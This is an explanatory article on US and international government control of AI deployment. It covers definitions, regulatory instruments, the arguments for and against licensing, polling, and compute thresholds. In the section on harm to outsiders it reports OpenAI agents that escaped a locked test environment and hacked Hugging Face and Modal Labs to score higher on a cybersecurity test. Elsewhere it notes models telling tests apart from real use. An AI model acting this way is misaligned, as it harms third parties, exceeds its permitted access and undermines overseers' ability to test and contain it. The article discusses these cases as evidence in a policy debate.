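# Government Control of AI Deployment: The Arguments, the Instruments and the Problem of Enforcement

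## What government control of AI deployment means

Government control of AI deployment is the use of public authority to decide whether, when and on what terms an AI system may reach people outside the company that built it. It ranges from a duty to publish safety information on the day of release to a permanent ban. Most American law on the subject is near the mild end of that range, though the US government has occasionally gone further. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes how the government used export controls that month to force the AI company Anthropic to take two models offline.

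### The basic terms

Deployment means making an AI system available to people outside its developer, by sale, online access or download. Internal use means the developer's own use of its model, including for AI research, before any release or without one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey for policymakers, counts both as deployment, one external and the other internal. American legislators keep them separate. California's law on the largest AI developers, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives a typical definition, under which deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Providing it mainly for development or evaluation does not count, so a company can show an unreleased model to an independent tester without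 triggering the law's release duties.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. That definition is too vague for a statute, so legislators usually use a compute threshold instead, an amount of training computation above which the rule applies. SB 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the main federal bill on frontier models, uses the same figure.

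Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. American politicians use "superintelligence" more broadly. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban "artificial superintelligence", which they define to include systems that only match human cognitive performance, and therefore AGI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the Trump administration has told federal agencies to call all AI "super intelligence", which would include simple tools such as spam filters.

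An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download and run. A closed model stays on computers that the developer controls or rents, and customers use it by sending requests over the internet.

A regulator is a public body with legal power to make or enforce rules for an industry. Many public bodies work on AI without being regulators. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests models for national security risks, but National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* describes its agreements with developers as voluntary. California assigned its Office of Emergency Services to receive AI safety reports. The FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security with power to write rules and license auditors.

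### The life of a model

Suppose that a large Californian company trains a new frontier model and plans to sell access to it in the United States and Europe. Its engineers collect and clean the data, then begin pre-training, in which the model learns from billions or trillions of examples. Bengio and colleagues estimate that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model for particular tasks. A government can first intervene during training, because it needs so many chips, which are physical goods that somebody has to sell and power. The government could restrict the chips or require permission for the training run. California does neither, but under SB 53 a company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts a training run of the required size, before there is any product.

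The company's own staff may then use the model to write code or help with research on its successor. Bengio and colleagues point out that outsiders see very little of this stage. A government that watches only product launches will miss it. The state can demand information about internal use or set conditions on it. SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

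Testing overlaps with training, since developers alternate between adjusting a model and checking the result. A state can require tests, require that an outsider run them, or run them itself. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking developers to submit advanced models for government review up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. Lau and colleagues stress that submission is formally voluntary. Whoever runs the tests, the results do not reliably predict what a model will do in the world, and Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use.

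A state has most to gain from acting at the point of release, because until then the developer can still withhold the model. A government could bar a company from deploying a model until a public authority approves it. The White House reportedly considered something like this in May 2026, and Kevin Hassett, one of its economic advisers, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines, according to the National Law Review. California requires much less. The company must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so it can release the report and the model at the same time, and no official has to read the report first.

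Once customers are using the model, the company watches for faults and issues updates. The state can ask for reports of accidents, inspect the model, or treat a large update as a new release. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It also requires a new transparency report for a substantially modified model. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model and may request access to the model, including its source code.

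Withdrawal comes last, and either the company or the state may choose it. To withdraw a closed model, the company simply stops answering requests. The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The American export controls of June 2026 had a similar effect until the Commerce Department rescinded them at the end of the month. According to WLRN, the AI Kill Switch Act proposed by two members of Congress would require developers of advanced systems to keep a working way to suspend or shut them down.

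None of this works for an open-weight model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases one-directional because a company can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back. People who have downloaded the weights keep them, and they can remove the safeguards or ignore a corrected version. An order to withdraw the model would bind the developer but would not stop people from running those copies. Release is therefore the last stage at which a state can act on the model itself, and later controls can apply only to the people who use it.

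### Before release, after harm

Some rules apply before a model is released, such as a requirement to test it or obtain permission for it. Others apply only after something has gone wrong, through fines for causing an accident or lawsuits by injured people. The trade-off between them is largely about evidence. A government that acts early has to rely on imperfect tests and may block a harmless product or impose a useless precaution, but if it waits for proof, some people will be harmed first. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". It is most severe where the harm would be very large or where nobody can undo the release, and in those cases compensation afterwards is a poor substitute for prevention.

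Many rules fall between the two, and small differences in drafting can move them closer to one or the other. Under California's SB 53, an intruder's theft of a frontier model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act omits that condition, so a federal official would hear of the theft while there was still time to act. Under this part of the California definition, the report could come only after someone was hurt.

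### Binding rules and voluntary commitments

The consequences for a company that does not comply matter just as much. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) observe in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* that voluntary guidance can describe a practice in more detail than a statute and still carry no penalty for ignoring it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the most prominent voluntary commitment of 2026. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed it on 29 September. They agreed to establish internal controls on their models, an internal team and an external auditor to check those controls, and a board committee to oversee the process. In December they set deadlines of 31 December 2026 for forming the team and hiring the auditor, and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*,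 2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it does not legally require the companies to keep their commitments or meet the deadlines.

In practice the two categories mix. SB 53 requires each large developer to write, publish and follow its own framework for managing catastrophic risk. The company chooses most of the content, but breaking its own commitments violates the law and carries civil penalties. Pressure can also make a request less optional than it looks. In the same month that it imposed the export controls on Anthropic, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit a new family of models to vetted partners. A company in that position would have reason to worry about the consequences of refusing.

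### Five instruments, from lightest to heaviest

The main instruments differ in how much they take out of the developer's hands.

| Instrument | What the developer still decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Whether and when to release, provided that it publishes the required information | California's SB 53 |
| Audit | Whether and when to release, with an outsider checking its safety work | Licensed auditors in the FRONTIER Act, still a bill |
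| Approval before release | When to apply; a public authority decides on release | The clearance scheme that the White House considered in May 2026 |
| Suspension | Very little about the suspended activity until the order ends | The export controls of June 2026 |
| Ban | Nothing within the banned class of systems | The Sanders and Casar proposal on superintelligence |

Audits vary in how much power they give the auditor. The FRONTIER Act would require a large developer to hire an outside firm every year to check that it has followed its own framework, a check that a company with a weak framework could pass easily. The very largest developers would also face a licensed "independent verification organization", which would judge whether the framework and the safety work are good enough. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An auditor who can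 apply that test and prescribe corrections is fairly close to an approving authority, even without a formal veto.

The order of approval and suspension is also open to argument. Approval applies to every covered model, including the harmless ones, while a suspension order applies only to the model that has alarmed the government. Approval is therefore the heavier burden if measured by the number of decisions it moves from companies to officials. Suspension ranks higher here because its effect on a given model is more severe, since it can take away a product that customers already depend on. The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act could stop further development as well as deployment, according to BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation. Suspension also depends on the lighter instruments, because a government that sees no reports or audits will seldom know which model to suspend.

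### The position in December 2026

The United States has no federal statute on frontier models. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own frontier safety laws, with New York's and Illinois's taking effect in January 2027. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) lists all three among the laws that the federal package would override. On 4 December, AP found no clear consensus in Congress on what a federal law should contain (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). Democrats take control of both houses in January, but the shape of their effort is still unclear, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The federal government therefore has the voluntary accord and whatever existing powers the administration chooses to use. The European Union has had a general AI law in force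 since August 2024, but amendments in July 2026 delayed some key obligations and added new prohibitions (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). China requires providers of many public generative AI services to pass a security review before launch. South Korea has a comprehensive AI statute, while Japan's 2025 act relies on guidance, information requests and public disclosure instead of penalties for private firms, as Prabhakar and colleagues note. Many developing countries have a national strategy or a draft bill but no AI statute in force.

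## The arguments for and against state control

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license powerful AI. The idea has since gained many supporters, including the heads of rival companies, and some determined opponents. The two sides rely on several arguments, and a reader can accept one without accepting the rest.

### From licensing to "pacing"

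Senator John Kennedy asked each witness at the 2023 hearing for two or three specific reforms. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Altman proposed an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also wanted independent audits and tests that a model must pass before deployment, such as whether it can copy itself and escape. When Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that anyone could license such a vast technology, Altman replied that he intended the scheme for systems approaching AGI, not for the models of 2023. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside him, wanted officials to act sooner. He asked for a safety review like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before any company introduced a product to 100 million people, and for an agency that could recall products afterwards.

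Congress did not create the agency, and by May 2025 Altman's emphasis had changed. He told another Senate hearing that the country should keep doing what had worked and "not make a silly mistake". Fortune (2025) described this testimony as very different from his appearance two years earlier.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, moved the other way. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, he explains why he had previously asked for little more than disclosure. In 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law would probably have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. Disclosure would provide evidence for a better law later. Anthropic therefore supported the transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois.

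Amodei thinks this evidence now exists. His main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found and exploited flaws in widely used software that nobody had noticed for nearly two decades, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and medicines, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed. Governments test aircraft before they carry passengers and can ground them. Amodei wants governments to have similar powers over models, limited to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

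The Mythos evidence directly concerns only cyberattacks. Amodei's statement that biological risks "may soon follow" is a forecast. The comparison with aircraft also depends on tests that predict how a product will behave in use, but the *International AI Safety Report* found that AI tests do not do this reliably.

On 28 July 2026 employees of the main AI companies published a joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), who reprints the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the signatories wanted the means to slow down later and did not ask for a slowdown now. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, counted 1,134 signatories on 28 July, 267 of them anonymous. Nolan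 (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported more than 1,200 a day later. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it.

The signatories were a small minority of staff, making up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff, according to a count reprinted by thezvi that used LinkedIn headcounts. The letter is good evidence that many senior researchers are worried, but weak evidence of what the typical employee thinks. Amodei has since written two more essays on pacing, the second of which was a November outline for Congress. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), written after that outline, described a chilly reception for his proposals outside Anthropic.

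### Harm to outsiders and the race between firms

A sale normally needs the agreement of only the buyer and the seller, but a dangerous model can also hurt people who never bought or used it. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI make this risk the centre of their case. They point to reports of AI agents hacking real companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software. Axios describes the best-known incident, which OpenAI revealed in July 2026. OpenAI's agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

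This supports state control only if two more premises hold. First, some of the harm must fall on people other than the developer, since otherwise the developer would take enough care for its own sake. Second, courts must be unable to make the developer pay for that harm afterwards. The second premise is most plausible for disasters, where the damages could exceed everything the company owns. In a case like the Hugging Face intrusion, the victim is easy to identify and can sue, so the argument supports liability at least as well as licensing. And because OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, a rule that covered only deployment would not have stopped them.

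Competition makes the problem worse. The employees wrote that each company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed, concluded that companies and countries must coordinate because none will stop alone. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. Suppose that two companies can each slow down or race, and give each outcome a score for how much a company likes it:

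| | The other company slows | The other company races |
|---|---|---|
| This company slows | 3 | 1 |
| This company races | 4 | 2 |

Racing is better for each company whatever the other does, since it gets 4 instead of 3 if the other slows and 2 instead of 1 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they slowed together. A penalty of more than one point for racing would make slowing the better choice in both columns. A government can impose such a penalty on every company in its territory. The companies would have trouble arranging it privately, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products.

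David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026, rejects this reasoning. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reprints his reply to Amodei and Altman, in which he told them to "go ahead" and slow down. He argues that their companies have a duopoly at the frontier and need nobody's permission. He adds that they face huge lawsuits if their products enable a damaging cyberattack, and that customers avoid models that behave unpredictably.

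The point about a duopoly is weak, because a prisoner's dilemma needs only two players. The point about lawsuits is better. Expected damages penalize racing, and if they exceed one point in the example, the companies will slow down without a regulator. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion, as Kahn reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (2026), so a company can stop briefly by itself. The companies say they cannot do so for long. They know their own position better than Sacks does, but a company that wanted help against its competitors would have reason to say the same.

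### Private knowledge, lasting harm and democratic choice

Outsiders also know far less than developers about what a model can do. Marcus told the Senate in 2023 that nobody outside OpenAI knew which data the company had used to train GPT-4. This matters for testing, since a model may answer correctly only because the answer was in its training data. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, thinks Congress should make the companies disclose under oath, among other things, which models they are training, how much computing power they are using, and whether they have withheld embarrassing safety results.

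The argument from private knowledge is that the public needs this information to judge the risk, but only the developer has it and may lose money by revealing it. A voluntary system will therefore leave some of the most important information undisclosed. This justifies a duty to disclose or to give testers access, but does not by itself justify a power to block releases, because an informed public might decide that a model was safe enough. Disclosure is also limited because, as Marcus said at the same hearing, the makers do not fully understand their own systems.

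If a mistake is permanent, nobody can learn from it and do better next time. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that warns of human extinction from AI, compares the danger to an unsafe bridge. He says some experts give AI a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation and others more than 90%. In comments that thezvi reprints, he argues that if engineers disagreed in this way about a bridge's safety, the authorities would close it immediately. He criticises the employees' letter for describing such a danger too mildly.

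The argument requires a serious chance of catastrophe and a way to act before it happens, but not a precise probability. Still, the figures for AI are personal estimates that differ enormously, whereas engineers can calculate the strength of a bridge from long experience of other bridges. If Soares's lower figure is right, the argument also seems to justify more than licensing, since a regulator that approved models with a 2% chance of destroying civilisation would be failing at its job. Delay can also do irreversible harm, for instance to someone who dies of a disease that faster research would have cured.

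Some supporters of control argue that a few executives have no right to make a choice that could change everybody's work and safety, even if their companies are careful and honest. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the letter, says that democratic processes, not individual companies, should set the pace of AI progress. Amodei said in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with the companies governing themselves, according to Fortune (2026). Opponents can reply that elected politicians also make a choice when they leave the matter to the market. Wiblin answers that American policy is now far out of line with what voters want, which makes opinion polls relevant to the argument.

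### Whether regulators know enough, and in time

Critics doubt that officials could make these decisions well. They usually draw on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people and that no central authority can gather it. Senator Kennedy put the objection more bluntly in 2023, when he asked witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI and might regulate it enthusiastically anyway.

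Amodei supplies some evidence for the objection from his own company, Anthropic, which has a voluntary safety framework. He writes that with a fixed list of requirements, the ones that matter little are likely to take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are not on the list. A company can rewrite its own list much more easily than Congress can change a statute.

The best reply to Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge is that a few companies hold most of what a safety regulator needs to know. The state can require them to hand it over or let a qualified outsider run the tests. An official who asks whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon does not need to know what every customer would pay for it. This reply works for narrow safety tests but fails for broader ones, such as the FRONTIER Act's test, which weighs benefits against catastrophic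 risk. The benefits depend on what millions of customers will do with the model, and that knowledge is scattered in the way Hayek described.

The computer scientist Ion Stoica (2026) would avoid some of these difficulties by regulating what AI systems do in practice, with continuous evaluation, instead of what developers imagine they could do. His approach needs less prediction and suits errors and frauds that show up in use, but it gives little protection against an irreversible first disaster.

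Timing creates a second problem, called the Collingridge dilemma after the British scholar David Collingridge. A government can easily change the course of a new technology but does not yet know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is clear, businesses and customers depend on the technology and changing it is expensive.

Amodei proposes that governments proceed in stages, starting with disclosure, using what they learn to write binding rules for proven dangers, and preparing to go further if models come to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft. The employees' letter applies similar reasoning to a slowdown, since its signatories want governments to build the tools before anyone knows whether they will need them. Staging reduces the risk of a bad early law, but it depends on politicians keeping up with the technology, and Amodei worries that the measures now under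 discussion are at least a year behind.

Wiblin expects the next major law to follow a shocking incident. The typical legislator involved will know less about AI than the specialists who work on it today, and the public may be angry enough to want to interfere with the companies for its own sake. He therefore advises people to draft good legislation now. Such a draft would help with both halves of the dilemma, provided the incident resembled the one its drafters had in mind.

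### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the firms it should restrain. This was Sacks's main charge against Anthropic in October 2025, when he accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). By August 2026 he was calling the proposed regulator a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where American drivers queue for their licences. He predicted that models would wait in line for their tests and that the process would become "pure regulatory capture", in remarks quoted by Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

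In Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), the conservative commentator Erick Erickson explains how this might work. He cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline industry and in 40 years never approved a new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline). He also argues that audits are a fixed cost. If complying with an audit rule cost $20 million a year, that would be about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue, at the annual rate of $65 billion that Kahn reports, but all the revenue of a start-up with sales of $20 million. Erickson prefers liability because its cost grows with the harm a product does.

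Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" in 2025 and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei responded to the point about smaller rivals in an August 2026 post, which Kahn summarises. He said that many of the rules he supports exclude companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most advanced models.

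A compute threshold would exempt the small start-up in the example, but a company about to reach the frontier would face the full cost just as it began to compete. Erickson thinks Meta is the rival most at risk because it releases open models. Yet he also puts Meta's profit last year at more than $60 billion, so it could easily afford audits. A 
safety standard that open-weight models could not pass, because nobody can recall them, would be a bigger problem for Meta. Such a standard would help Anthropic and OpenAI, but it might still be justified if the models are dangerous enough.

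Kahn adds that regulated markets can stay competitive. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety and labour rules, even if large chains comply more easily. The example is less informative about the AI industry, where the cost of computing power already limits the field to a few companies.

Industry can also use its influence to prevent regulation. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports such a case from May. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that tracks corporate influence on government, notes that Sacks held many AI investments while he worked in the White House. He now co-chairs a presidential advisory council, and the group counts 12 of its 13 members as industry executives or venture capitalists with significant AI investments. These ties don't refute his charge against Anthropic, but they do mean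 that leaving AI unregulated also serves particular companies.

Some critics share Sacks's suspicion of company heads but want much stronger regulation than he does. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely and believes Amodei is sincere, but objects to letting him design the remedy. Karpf thinks every proposal in Amodei's September essay benefits Anthropic, including the plan to place outside evaluators such as the non-profit METR inside AI companies.

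Karpf asks who would pay those evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so a poorly paid evaluator with the same skills would eventually apply for one. A well-paid evaluator would probably depend on funders who are also invested in Anthropic. Amodei compares the arrangement to bank supervision, but banks admit supervisors because the law requires it. Karpf thinks a closer comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal. He would rather see the Federal Trade Commission use its existing powers more aggressively, as its former chair Lina Khan has urged.

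Sacks and Karpf both doubt METR's independence. Sacks sees this as a reason to have no approval system, while Karpf sees it as a reason for the state to run and enforce one. Amodei's June proposal goes some way towards Karpf's position, since the government would either do the testing itself or authorise and inspect the organisations that do it. A proposal can still be good if its author profits from it. The author's interest matters most in details that outsiders cannot easily check, such as the choice of tests and the level of the threshold, so legislators have most reason to write those details themselves.

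### The race with China

Sacks's other main objection is that "China's gonna win if we do this", because American aviation and drug regulators take years to approve new products. He told CBS News in September 2026 that China would "race ahead" if American companies paused, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. President Trump has rejected stronger rules for similar reasons. Their argument has three premises: that control would slow American companies considerably, that China would not accept comparable limits, and that losing the lead would be worse than the dangers control would reduce.

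The delay depends on the type of control. Amodei accepts that a new medicine typically spends seven or eight years in the regulatory process, and the same essay warns that this system will become backlogged when AI produces many more drug candidates. Both points count against his use of drug regulation as a model for AI. He can answer that drug trials need slow experiments on people, while AI models can be tested on computers. The voluntary review that Trump ordered in June allows at most 30 days. A month matters little if American companies are several years ahead, but a good deal if their lead is only a few months. An agency with too few testers could take much longer and produce the queue that Sacks predicts.

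Kahn points out that some of China's AI rules, including those on identifying AI-generated content, are already stricter than those in the United States. So regulation and a strong AI industry are compatible there. But a country with such rules may still refuse to slow its most advanced research, and Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement. The employees' letter calls for an international effort partly because, if only one country slowed down, others could carry on.

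Amodei agrees with Sacks about how much is at stake. He writes that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He proposes denying China advanced chips and building a coalition of democracies with shared safety rules. A longer lead would leave more time for testing. Wiblin raises the possibility that the Chinese government is stealing the weights of American models. If it is, faster progress in the United States also speeds up China, and a law requiring companies to secure their weights would protect the American lead better than having no rules.

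Stoica takes a middle position. He accepts that if regulation slows only the United States, leadership will move elsewhere and the world will be no safer. He also thinks clear rules about results could increase public trust, which would help American companies sell their products.

### The state's own power

A government that can block a model for being dangerous might also block one for being inconvenient. In 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called AI regulation "the foundation of a new totalitarianism" (Fortune, 2024). In Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), Sacks describes how such control could develop. Congress would create a department of AI that must approve every frontier model. Officials would send the company their concerns, which it would have to address before releasing the model. The concerns would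 then spread from weapons to "disinformation", and the government would end up controlling what AI systems tell people.

Sacks's evidence is the pressure that officials put on social media companies during the Covid-19 pandemic. It makes the danger plausible but does not show that a safety agency would act the same way. At least one politician wants an agency with the necessary powers. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, campaigned for one that could inspect laboratories, block releases and order a shutdown.

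Supporters of control respond by proposing legal limits. Amodei would limit the blocking power to the four dangers he identifies and add protections against political favouritism. He also argues that neither governments nor companies can safely hold full control over AI, so each must check the other. According to Freedom Bunker, a bipartisan Senate bill under negotiation would let companies challenge a blocking decision in federal court. These limits would make open censorship harder but do less to prevent quiet pressure, since a company that needs approval for its next model has reason to avoid annoying the people who grant it.

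The American government has also shown that it can act without a new law. Anthropic says it received about 90 minutes' warning and no specific reasons when the Commerce Department's order forced its two models offline in June 2026. Sacks defended the administration's position the next day. A statute with published tests, a duty to give reasons and a right of appeal would be more restrained than that order. But it would restrain the government only if it also limited the older powers. Otherwise, a future administration could choose whichever route suited it.

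### Disagreements about facts and about values

Several of these disputes are about facts, and evidence could narrow them. Officials could measure how long model reviews take. Economists could study whether compliance costs discourage new companies and whether the threat of lawsuits changes how developers behave. Researchers could check how often pre-release tests predict later problems. The chance of a catastrophe is also a factual question, but nobody can measure it by waiting to see how often one happens, so experts may still disagree about it when governments have to decide.

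Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Two people who accept the same estimate of the risk might still disagree about how much risk society should accept in return for faster medical progress. They might also disagree about whether to fear the abuse of power more from a company or from a state. Kahn quotes Sacks as saying that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks's side thinks it is "too powerful to centralize". That is mostly a disagreement about whom to trust with power, although there is some historical evidence on both sides.

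The argument about China involves a question of fact, whether China would match an American slowdown, which negotiators could explore. It also involves a value judgment about whether an American lead is worth a greater risk to everybody, and people outside the United States may well judge that differently.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Polls show what people want from their government, though not whether a policy would work. Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a survey of US adults from 17 to 23 February in which 63% chose "too quickly", 19% "at about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly". The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a poll eight months later by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which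 64% chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast".

Most Americans also want more regulation. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* found that 65% thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the centre's survey of February and March 2026 had 1,330 respondents.

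Support is higher still for particular powers, though the wording of the questions matters more here. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a poll of 1,690 adults published on 13 July with a margin of error of 2.8 points, found that 89% favoured independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. It also found that 80% favoured federal authority to block the release of an AI system "found to pose a risk". That phrase implies that somebody has already identified the risk correctly, but critics doubt that regulators can do so. The question also doesn't mention drawbacks, such as delay or the loss of a useful product.

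The *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), from the advocacy group AIPI, found in June that nearly three times as many voters preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models as preferred voluntary review. One question in the group's survey of 10 and 11 June (AIPI, 2026) introduces testing before release by mentioning "cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks, or other dangerous uses". That list may make respondents more likely to support the tests.

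Poll questions that mention a policy's downside are more informative. Wiblin cites a finding that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. In an AP-NORC poll that asked about each priority separately, about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half said the same of promoting innovation and slightly fewer of competing with China.

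The same public doubts the people who would write and apply the rules. In Verasight's poll, 43% thought industry-drafted regulations mainly benefited the companies, and only 9% thought they mainly protected the public. About four in ten adults told AP and NORC they trusted neither party on AI.

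## What the rules cover: models, companies or uses

A law on AI can determine who must obey it by the technical properties of a model, the size of a company, or the use of AI, such as deciding who gets a job or a loan. Each test leaves some cases out, and stricter duties do not address the dangers in those cases. California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act start with the model and add conditions about the company. The European Union starts with the use but also has rules for models.

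### Models and compute thresholds

Ideally, a law about dangerous models would cover only those models, but nobody knows which they are until someone has tested them. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) add that such a law would discourage testing, because a company that never tested for a dangerous ability would never come under it. Legislators therefore use training computation as a proxy for danger, because developers can calculate it before training starts and larger training runs have generally produced more capable models.

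Engineers estimate the computation for a language model with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and the tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to run the model and about four more to work out how to adjust it. (Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and then only that fraction counts.) A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens needs

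6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations,

which is 10% below the 10^26 line in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. Now suppose that the developer spends another 2 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and the training process strengthens whatever worked. The total rises to 1.1 × 10^26. A law that counted only the original run would still exempt the model. The US House of Representatives bill counts later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial modifications, so the model would be over its line. Later training makes up 18% of the total here, which is realistic. Ball and Ramakrishnan reported in mid-2025 that industry observers put the share at 10 to 20% and that many expected it to grow.

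The EU's AI Act sets a much lower threshold of 10^25 operations, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". This model's first training run alone would use nine times that many.

A law that counts later training still leaves open what other computation to include. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask how to treat computation that another model uses to generate training data, runs that fail and restart, and models that keep learning after release. If a failed experiment used 1.5 × 10^25 of the operations in the example, whether the law applied would depend on whether those operations counted. Officials can answer these questions, but two states may answer them differently, and a company near the threshold will prefer whichever answer keeps it below.

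A deeper problem is that a fixed threshold can become too high and too low at the same time. If a better training method halves the computation needed for a given level of ability, a developer can match a model that took 1.1 × 10^26 operations using only 5.5 × 10^25. The new model is as dangerous as the old one, but the law no longer covers it. Cheaper chips have the opposite effect. They let companies far behind the frontier afford 10^26 operations, so the law covers models that are no longer unusual.

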